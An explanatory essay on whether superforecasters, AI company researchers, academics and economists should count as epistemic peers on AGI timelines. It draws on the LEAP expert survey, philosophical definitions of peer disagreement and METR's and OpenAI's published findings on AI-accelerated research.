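# Whether superforecasters, AI company researchers, academics and economists are epistemic peers on AGI timelines

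## The four groups of forecasters and how far they differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI will arrive. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Well-informed people give medians that differ by decades.

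Much of the debate draws on four groups. AI company researchers build the most advanced models and see them before release. Academic AI researchers study the same technology at universities. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so. Economists study how technologies spread and affect output and wages.

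Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question when they have equally good evidence and reason about it equally well. It is hard to say whether superforecasters, AI company researchers, academics and economists are peers on AGI timelines, because they know different things and have practised different skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses."

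### Who is in each group

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked members of all four groups the same questions in a roughly monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). After three waves, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The superforecasters come from a list that the company Good Judgment Inc. keeps. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. The rest did very well on the company's public forecasting site. They didn't need to know anything about AI to qualify, but the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first LEAP surveys, compared with 44 for the median expert. 47% of the superforecasters'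 written explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

LEAP's academics are its computer scientists. The institute invited the most-cited authors in AI, across age groups, and researchers with top-rated papers at the leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 76 who answered, 41 are professors and ten are among the 200 most-cited authors in the field. They work on advancing some part of AI, and 80,000 Hours points out that this is a different skill from forecasting the field as a whole, and that a specialist in one type of algorithm may have no particular feel for broad trends.

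LEAP includes company researchers in a broad category called industry, which has 76 members. Only 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is chiefly a chipmaker. Another 21 worked for other large model developers or well-funded AI companies, or had contributed to leading language models. The remaining 35 qualified in other ways, such as through the computer science literature or a recommendation from another panellist. So about a quarter of the industry panellists are insiders at the five leading companies, and they are the most likely to have private evidence, meaning a company's unpublished results, models and plans.

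Insiders were also less likely than other invited experts to answer the survey. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the experts the institute invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to the lab staff who did answer, which raises their share to 16%. This weighting cannot recover the opinions of those who didn't answer, who may well include the people with the most sensitive knowledge.

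The 68 economists, 54 of them professors, include widely cited authors on AI and technology, members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people who attend economics conferences on AI. They mostly study what happens after a technology exists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about this stage, meaning what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will come.

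LEAP's largest category is AI policy experts, who are not one of the four groups. Many of the 119 work at think tanks such as Brookings and RAND. The first report weights each category of expert equally in its totals, so policy experts account for a quarter of the weight behind "the median expert". The panel also overrepresents people with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. They made up 28% of the experts who answered, compared with 14% of those invited. Reducing their weight to 14% did not meaningfully change the results.

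People can belong to two groups at once. LEAP sorts its experts by current employer, so a well-cited academic who has moved to a leading lab counts as industry, even if they were invited because of a conference paper. This seems to happen often, since the 59% of industry panellists for whom Murphy and colleagues have citation data have a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists.

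Some superforecasters know a great deal about AI, too. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an exceptional record and long experience with AI, gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. A year earlier, 33 superforecasters who didn't specialise in AI had used the same definition, and their forecast reached 25% only in the late 2040s. 80,000 Hours, which compares the two forecasts, cautions that Samotsvety's members are selected partly by their interest in AI, and people who take up a subject tend to think it important. ChatGPT also came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's own 2022 dates were considerably later than its 2023 ones. Knowledge of AI therefore explains an unknown part of the gap.

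### The panel's AGI dates

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. AGI in this wave means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (going by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
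- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

This definition is demanding, since AI that falls short in a single occupation or costs too much does not meet it. Neither does a system that a company has built but not yet put on sale, which matters for comparisons with insiders, who may be thinking of the day they first see it work. The institute is not entirely consistent about the bar. A footnote to the same results describes it as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and in most professions top performance is far above the 90th percentile.

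The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

These dates are easy to misquote because they are conditional on the panel reaching agreement this century. The median expert gives a 20% chance that it will not. The ordinary median is therefore the year in which the conditional probability, multiplied by 0.8, reaches 50%. This requires a conditional probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% published for 2050 and the 75% published for 2065. Linear interpolation puts that year at about 2057.

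| Year | Chance, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 (interpolated) | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So adding back the 20% moves the experts' headline date by seven years. This figure is rough, because the true curve between 2050 and 2065 may not be straight, and the panellist who gave the median answer to the first question may not have given the median answer to the second. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance by 2047.

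The next two waves provide no newer AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports Wave 9, which covered catastrophes and other harms. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports Wave 10, which ran into July 2026 and covered possible benefits such as longer lives and faster growth. The Wave 8 summary reports the experts as one group, so any comparison of economists with academics or industry staff has to use the first three waves, from 2025.

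### Forecasting a vote

Panellists in Wave 8 were forecasting what most of their colleagues will say about AGI, which is not quite the same as forecasting AGI. The institute pays prizes for accuracy, so it needs an outcome it can check. It can check the result of a vote, but people may well still be arguing over whether AGI exists after it does.

A method of this kind led to an error in LEAP's first report. In the first wave, panellists read three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and forecast what percentage of the panel would pick each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match to reality. The experts' average forecast for the rapid scenario was 23% of the panel, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

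In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Bouchard also complained about anchoring. In the slowest scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, so panellists who expected less had no lower option. A co-author of the report replied that the question asked only for the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

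The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, put numbers on the first objection. Take a panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. This panellist also thinks the panel will call progress rapid with 90% probability if it is, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

The panellist answers 36% even though their belief about AI is still 23%. Forecasting the share of votes is also complicated because the best answer depends on the scoring rule. It is the average of the possible shares under squared error and their median under absolute error. Few people will have worked this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question.

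The institute reworded its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its authors, defended asking about the panel, saying that the institute can score the answers. He also said that the mistake had no large effect on the main findings. That seems fair for a report with 18 questions, although, as titotal notes, only a handful of them concerned AI progress in general, including this one.

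For the AGI question in Wave 8, the institute asked for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, so the 80% is a probability. A smaller problem remains, because the answer also depends on whether the panel recognizes AGI. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive this century but doubts that the panel will admit it should answer less than 100%. The dates are probably a little late as well, since a majority needs time to notice AGI and be convinced, though a lenient panel could declare it too early.

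The format helps in comparing groups because everyone predicts the same outcome, whatever they privately mean by AGI. But it can also hide disagreement, since a sceptical economist and an optimistic engineer may hold quite different views of AI and still make the same guess about how a few hundred colleagues will vote.

### How much the groups disagree

In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues did not find that economists were more sceptical and AI company staff more enthusiastic, as people tend to assume. They compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in pairs, on every forecast where one direction clearly meant faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The surplus is small and hard to interpret because the comparisons are far from independent. The same people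 answered all the questions, and many of the forecasts concern the same quantity in different years.

Experts and superforecasters differed somewhat more. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. In one of the widest gaps, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and the median superforecaster thought 8%. Superforecasters expected more from AI in drug discovery than experts did. By the spring of 2026, they also expected AGI sooner, though only by three years.

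Three years is very little compared with each forecaster's own uncertainty. The median expert's range from the 25% date to the 75% date spans 26 years.

A small difference between averages also means that the groups overlap almost completely, and a calculation shows how completely. This is an illustration with invented groups. Suppose that AGI dates in two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that the averages lie 0.2 standard deviations apart. Pick one person at random from each group. The gap between their two dates has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The chance that the person from the later group gives the later date is therefore

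Φ(0.2 / 1.41) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 56%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would give 50%. If the groups are the same size, membership accounts for about 1% of the variation in dates, and the other 99% lies between people in the same group.

The invented gap is close to the measured one. Murphy and colleagues calculated the chance that a random expert forecasts faster progress than a random superforecaster, minus the chance of the reverse. Averaged over LEAP's early forecasts, the difference was 9.8%, or odds of about 55 to 45 that the expert's forecast is the faster one. For self-driving cars, the odds were a little over two to one.

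Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are small, so none of this proves that the expert groups agree. By a standard rule of thumb, a comparison of 76 industry staff with 68 economists has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly half a standard deviation or more, which is over twice the gap in the illustration. If only the 20 panellists from the five leading companies were compared with the economists, the difference would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. If insiders were noticeably more bullish than everyone else, LEAP might well miss it.

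The heads of the AI companies are more bullish. Murphy and colleagues summarise their predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, about two decades before the panel's median. Part of that gap may come from different definitions. The leaders seldom define AGI, and their definitions are unlikely to require beating the 90th percentile in every occupation at five times the cost of labour. They also need to raise money, which may bias their predictions. Even so, 80,000 Hours advises against dismissing them, because they have the best view of the next generation of models.

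AI company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd sits on the LEAP panel and says he also underestimated progress. He scored forecasts of near-term matters such as benchmark results and company revenue, but forecasts of AGI dates have not yet been scored.

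Company leaders are also few in number and in an unusual position, and their employees may not share their AGI timelines. LEAP provides little evidence on this because it has only 20 panellists from the leading companies.

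## The conditions for treating another forecaster as a peer

Someone who expects AGI in 2032 has reason to reconsider after learning that an equally well-placed forecaster expects it in 2055. That reason is weaker if the other forecaster is badly placed. Philosophers have defined "equally well placed" in several ways, and the choice of definition matters a great deal when the forecasters know different things.

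### The definitions

Philosophers usually credit the term "epistemic peer" to Gary Gutting, whose *Religious Belief and Religious Skepticism* (1982) applied it to people who are alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues." Epistemic virtues are the qualities that make someone good at finding out what is true. Gutting's definition doesn't require peers to have the same evidence, so an AI company researcher and an outsider could be peers even if only one of them had seen the company's next model.

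Kelly (2005) added a condition about evidence in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. He defined two people as peers on a question if and only if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Two people with the same documents are not equally familiar with the evidence if one has read them carefully and the other has only skimmed them. So the extra time that superforecasters spent on the early LEAP surveys could have made them more familiar with the evidence than the experts, even if they read nothing that the experts lacked.

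Kelly also notes that a person's virtues vary by subject. Someone may be objective about most things but unable to judge their own work, and an engineer who forecasts an employer's product may have a similar problem. Kelly does not require peers to be exactly equal. Two people count as the same height by everyday standards even if a precise instrument would find a difference, and everyday standards for intelligence or thoughtfulness are similarly loose.

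Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, begins with two conditions much like Kelly's. Peers have considered all the same evidence (evidential equality) and respond equally well to evidence of that kind (cognitive parity). Christensen then relaxes evidential equality to evidential parity, which allows the evidence to differ as long as it is equally good. Two pollsters who survey different but comparable samples have evidential parity. If their results conflict, neither has grounds to trust their own poll more, and each should move towards the other's result.

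Christensen adds that a slightly smaller sample would still deserve a good deal of weight. With samples of 1,000 and 800 people, for example, weighting by size gives the smaller poll 44% of the total weight.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) counts someone as your peer on a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. This definition has no separate conditions for evidence and virtue, and Elga admits that it is nonstandard. He defends it by arguing that someone can meet all the standard conditions without being your peer. You might regard a friend as just as clever, careful, informed and unbiased as you are, but still think the friend would be more likely to be wrong if you disagreed. It would be odd to call that friend your peer on the claim.

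Elga's definition concerns whom you *count* as a peer, because evidence about advisers can be misleading. When you assess an adviser, you have to set aside your own reasoning about the disputed claim, but you should consider what you learn about the circumstances of the disagreement. If you know that a friend can't think straight in hot weather and the two of you disagree on a hot day, you should trust the friend less than usual. You should also trust a panellist less if you learn that they misread the survey question, as at least one LEAP superforecaster did.

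### Elga's test as a formula

Suppose forecasters A and B answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035. A is correct with probability a and B with probability b, whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, a mistake by A makes a mistake by B neither more nor less likely.

If A and B disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that A is right and B is wrong is a(1 − b), and the chance of the reverse is b(1 − a). So the probability that A is right, given that they disagree, is

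a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

If A and B are each right 70% of the time, the probability that A is right when they disagree is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.21) = 50%, and they are peers by Elga's test. If A is right 80% of the time and B 70%, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 63%, so B is still right in more than a third of their disagreements. The same ten-point gap matters more when both are very reliable. At 95% and 85%, A is right in 77% of their disagreements.

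These figures apply before anyone knows which forecaster said yes. Someone who does know must also consider how likely AGI by 2035 seemed beforehand. Opposite answers from two equally reliable forecasters cancel out, so a person who started at 30% should stay at 30%.

Forecasters' errors are often correlated, because they read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks. Multiplying their separate probabilities, as the formula does, then gives the wrong answer, and the calculation also needs the chance that both are wrong at once. Subtracting that chance from each forecaster's error rate gives the chance that only that forecaster is wrong. The results below are for forecasters who are right 80% and 70% of the time.

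| Chance that both are wrong | Only B is wrong | Only A is wrong | Chance that A is right, if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent errors) | 24% | 14% | 63% |
| 15% | 15% | 5% | 75% |
| 20% (B makes every mistake that A makes) | 10% | 0% | 100% |

When A and B make the same mistake, they don't disagree. If A is more reliable, then the more mistakes they share, the more likely it is that B is the one who is wrong when they disagree, so even a modest advantage can become decisive. If they are equally reliable, each has a 50% chance of being wrong when they disagree, however many mistakes they share.

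Most forecasters of AGI give probabilities, which are seldom simply right or wrong. Christensen describes two meteorologists with the same training, the same data and equally good records. One gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%, and Christensen thinks it obvious that each should revise their forecast. Their records can be equal by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

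The Brier score also lets us apply a version of Elga's test to probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and another gives it 30%. If your probability is p, you should expect their Brier scores to exceed the best achievable score by (0.6 − p)² and (0.3 − p)². These are equal only when p is 0.45, so anyone who expects the two to score equally well on this question must give AGI by 2035 a 45% chance, halfway between their forecasts. Christensen likewise holds that people with excellent reason to think they are equally prone to error should come close to splitting the difference.

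### More evidence against better reasoning

An AI company researcher may have more evidence than a superforecaster, while the superforecaster reasons better from public evidence. Whether the actual groups differ in this way is an empirical question, but suppose that one pair does, and that the two advantages offset each other exactly.

In a simple model with invented numbers, a forecaster's evidence favours the true answer with probability e, and the forecaster interprets it correctly with probability r. The forecaster is right if both go well, or if both go badly and the mistakes cancel. Reliability is therefore

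er + (1 − e)(1 − r).

If the insider has excellent evidence (e = 0.9) and fair judgement (r = 0.75), and the superforecaster has fair evidence (e = 0.75) and excellent judgement (r = 0.9), each is right 0.675 + 0.025 = 70% of the time.

The forecasters are not peers by Kelly's definition, because they are unequal in both evidence and epistemic virtue. They are not peers by Gutting's definition either, because of the difference in virtue alone. They are peers by Elga's definition, because each is equally likely to be mistaken when they disagree.

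Kelly says that we should give considerable weight to the judgement of someone with better evidence or greater virtue, at least if we don't claim "some compensating advantage," and then concentrates on pairs where neither person has any advantage. That suits Kelly's purpose of finding out whether disagreement alone should change anyone's mind, since a difference in evidence could itself be a reason to do so.

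Elga's definition is more useful for groups with mixed expertise because a reader with two conflicting forecasts wants to know how likely each is to be right. If an insider and an outsider are not peers in Kelly's sense, the insider could still be a far better forecaster, a far worse one or just as good. Kelly's definition would also prevent insiders and outsiders from counting as peers while companies keep important results secret, even if their forecasts were equally accurate, so the question would be settled without examining the forecasters.

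King (2012), in *Disagreement*, applies the same reasoning to skills. King holds that intelligence and the intellectual virtues belong in definitions of peerhood mainly because they make people reliable, so someone who is better at logic and someone who is better at reading instruments can be equally good judges of a scientific question overall. King still requires peers to have the same evidence. But if reliability is what matters and one skill can make up for another, there is little reason to deny that better evidence can make up for weaker skills.

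Elga's test requires knowing how reliable the forecasters are, but nobody has yet been scored on the date of AGI. Anyone applying the test has to estimate reliability from indirect signs, such as what evidence a person has seen, how carefully they have studied it, how well they have forecast other things and what might bias them. Kelly's conditions largely cover these signs, so they remain useful as a checklist for estimating the reliability that Elga's test requires.

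Two forecasters whose advantages offset each other can also stop being peers when one shares private evidence with the other. If the insider in the model shares all the private evidence, the superforecaster's reliability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, while the insider's stays at 70%. They now have the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it, and the superforecaster is right in 70% of their remaining disagreements.

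### Why exact peers are rare

King argues that peers in the strict sense hardly ever disagree about anything complicated and also have good reason to think that they are peers. Such a case has to meet four conditions:

- The two people really disagree about the same claim.
- They have the same relevant evidence.
- They are equally disposed to respond to it well.
- They have good reason to think that all of this is true.

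Disagreements about AGI often don't meet the first condition, because company leaders and LEAP panellists, for example, may mean different things by the term.

The condition about evidence is even harder to meet. King imagines two philosophers who want to share all their evidence about free will. They read the same books and articles, go to the same conferences and keep matching logs of their hours of study. Almost nobody does this. Even these two share only their arguments, and on some accounts evidence also includes experiences, intuitions and background beliefs, which one person cannot transfer to another by describing them. A researcher who has used an unreleased model for months may have a sense of its abilities that a list of test results would not convey.

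Some philosophers also require peers to have disclosed their reasons to each other. Lackey's *What should we do when we disagree?* describes two colleagues who have spent ten years telling each other every reason they have for and against the existence of God. An AI company insider bound by a confidentiality agreement could not disclose every reason behind their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

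King says the most straightforward way to check for equal dispositions is to compare track records, which are often hard to find. King does allow that peers may be common on simple matters, or among beginners who all know very little.

One objection is that King's standard is too strict, since small differences shouldn't matter. King replies that people are often far from equal even by ordinary standards, and that under a looser standard, disagreement with a peer may not be a reason to doubt your own view. Two detectives might share all their evidence except the clue that proves the suspect's guilt. A loose enough standard would make them peers, but the one with the clue can reasonably ignore the other's doubts. A single unpublished result could be as decisive for AGI timelines, so knowing that an insider and an outsider share most of their evidence isn't enough to treat them as peers.

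Biro and Lampert go further in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, arguing that strict peers cannot disagree at all. They define strict peers as people who have identical evidence and equal abilities, and who use those abilities equally well on the question at hand. If one of them accepts a claim and the other doesn't, then either their evidence differs or they have handled it differently, so they are not strict peers. The argument depends on requiring equal performance on the question itself. Two people with equally good records in mental arithmetic can still get different answers because one of them slips, and most of the literature is about such cases.

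### What rough or unknown parity calls for

Even if strict peers are this rare, King warns against concluding that forecasters can ignore each other. In most real disputes, it is unclear who has the better evidence or judgement, and King suggests that this is itself a problem. King offers sceptics a principle that does not mention peers: if you know that someone disagrees with you, and you have no reason to think that you are more likely to be correct, then your belief isn't rational. King leaves open how often people are in that situation, and what would count as a reason.

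Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, considers two friends who disagree over socialised healthcare. They surely differ in what they have read and in what they are good at. But to keep their view, either friend needs a positive and independent reason to think that the other is worse placed to judge. The fact that they are not equals is not enough, because it would be just as true if the other friend were the better judge. Similarly, an insider who disagrees with a superforecaster needs grounds to think that the insider's private evidence outweighs any difference in judgement, and the superforecaster needs grounds to think that it doesn't.

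The formula shows how close unknown parity comes to the real thing. Suppose you are sure that one of you is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, but have no idea which is which. By symmetry, you should be 50% confident of being right when you disagree, exactly as with a known peer. If you are 70% sure that you are the better one, the figure is

0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.37 ≈ 55%.

A fairly confident belief in one's own superiority therefore justifies only a slight preference for one's own answer, unless the superiority is large.

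Kelly argues that someone who has thoroughly scrutinised the evidence can rationally keep their view even when a true peer disagrees, provided the evidence supports it. Christensen responds with an example in which someone who is ordinarily good at arithmetic calculates that each person at a restaurant table owes $43, while 17 expert calculators at the table all get $45. It would be grossly irrational for that person to remain as confident as before, even if $43 happened to be correct. This seems right, and it applies more strongly to AGI, because a forecaster has no quick way to check who assessed the evidence properly.

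Biro and Lampert take a middle position, that disagreement with a near-peer may be a reason to re-examine one's evidence but is not itself evidence against one's belief. When two people disagree about a restaurant bill, this distinction hardly matters, because rechecking the sum will usually find the mistake. But a forecaster who rechecks the case for AGI in 2032 will probably find the same arguments as convincing as before. On Biro and Lampert's view, the forecaster can then keep that date, while on Christensen's it should still change.

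Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that cognitive biases distort how people assess their own and others' abilities, and that people can't detect this by introspection. Betts concludes that nobody should be confident of having identified a peer in a dispute over a belief they care about, and that philosophers' advice on peer disagreement may not suit real disagreements. But the same biases make it just as risky to conclude that someone is *not* a peer. An AI researcher who finds it obvious that economists don't understand the technology, or an economist who finds it obvious that engineers don't understand the economy, has at least as much reason to doubt that judgement as someone who thinks they have found a peer.

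### Questions, persons and groups

All the definitions since Kelly's make peerhood relative to a question. Elga says you might count a friend as a peer on arithmetic but as less than a peer on euthanasia. King's example is a caddy who has a lower IQ than the golfer but is better at judging which way a putt will curve.

Under LEAP's definition, when AGI arrives depends on price and commercial release as well as capability. A forecaster can be well placed to predict one of these but not another.

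Treating two people as peers on the whole question can then waste what each knows about part of it. An insider might give a 60% chance that a company will build a capable enough system by 2035, and a 90% chance that, if so, it will also be on sale at a low enough price by then, for an overall chance of 54%. An economist might give 30% and 50%, for an overall chance of 15%. Averaging the two totals gives about 35%. But if the insider is the better judge of what companies can build, and the economist of prices and sales, it makes more sense to combine the insider's 60% with the economist's 50%, which gives 30%. The two combined estimates are close here, but splitting the question also shows that the insider and the economist disagree about both parts.

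Peerhood is also a relation between individuals. Being a superforecaster or an economist is only indirect evidence of how reliable someone is on a given question, just as a degree is indirect evidence of knowledge.

Another invented example shows how weak that evidence can be. In one group, 60% of members are right 80% of the time and the rest are right 60% of the time. In a second group, the shares are reversed. The average reliabilities are 72% and 68%, so if you know only which groups two people belong to, the one from the first group has about a 55% chance of being right when they disagree. If you then learn that this person is one of the first group's weaker members and the other is one of the second group's stronger ones, the chance that the person from the second group is right becomes 73%, which reverses the judgment you made from the labels alone. LEAP's labels are rough too, as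 only about a quarter of its industry panellists work at the five leading companies.

A group's median forecast can be much more accurate than a typical member's. Elga accepts that if 99 people whom you count as peers have independently reached a different answer from yours, their combined opinion should swamp your own. The majority of 11 forecasters who are each right 70% of the time will be right about 92% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. So two groups whose members are peers, person for person, may produce medians that differ greatly in accuracy. Having many researchers might do little to improve a company's median if they all rely on the same internal results, and a smaller group with more varied sources could do better.

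## What AI company researchers know that outsiders do not

AI company researchers can claim better evidence about AGI than outsiders because they use models months before the public does, and some of them can see how the training of the next ones is going. By Elga's test, this evidence makes them better placed only if it makes them more likely than outsiders to be right when the two groups disagree. That depends on what the private evidence is about and how long it stays private. In the autumn of 2026, disclosures by and about OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually good basis for judging both points.

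### Kinds of private evidence

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has seen a good deal of this evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. The non-public evidence behind that report included internal tests of AI research skill, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey on the use of models. For a longer investigation later in the year, Anthropic also gave METR training measurements, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform, according to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

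Companies publish little about who can see what. The last column of this table is an inference from how they divide the work.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Who probably sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Benchmark scores, experience of working with the model | Most research staff, unless security rules restrict a model |
| Training trends | Gains from new methods, or from more training | The teams that train models, and research leaders |
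| Research productivity | Agents' success rates, amount of code, staff surveys | Everyone sees their own; managers and a few analysts see the totals |
| Computing plans | Chip orders, data centres, the size of the next training run | Executives, finance and infrastructure staff |

Two employees of the same company can have different evidence. An engineer who uses the newest model all day may never have seen the training trends that suggest how much better the next one is likely to be. Access to a model can also narrow suddenly, as it did in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model to high-security research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities.

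Employees also see inside only one company. An OpenAI researcher is an outsider when it comes to Anthropic's unreleased models, and the first AGI may come from either company or neither. METR's staff have worked inside both companies, so they may have better evidence than most insiders on some questions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

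METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

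METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is very unsure. It also found that AI without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore know roughly what METR concluded but can't check most of its reasons.

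METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If people who have seen this private evidence are still so unsure, access to it cannot give insiders as large an advantage as the decisive clue gives the detective in King's example.

The published part of the assessment adds less to earlier public evidence than its headline suggests. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, finds that the best public score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Mowshowitz agrees that, from public models alone, one could argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's internal models make that much harder to believe. But Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in a system card, the technical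 document that accompanies a new model, and the latest internal models raised it only to 1.9.

Even so, the assessment surprised some people who study AI research full time. Mowshowitz recounts that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The gap between their expectations and METR's finding therefore gives some indication of how informative the private evidence was.

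### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. Before June, the agents' total running time in the research organisation was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Very little of their output was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

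In *The jagged frontier*, the sequel published on 18 November in its *Research acceleration* (2026) series, OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the results were uneven, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but only a quarter of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

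These figures may well make AGI look further away to someone who has seen only the public benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers. Yet at OpenAI, agents fail at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and OpenAI has to estimate how long each of its tasks would take a person. Real research is probably also messier than a test. Outsiders can see some of this weakness too. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked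 models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

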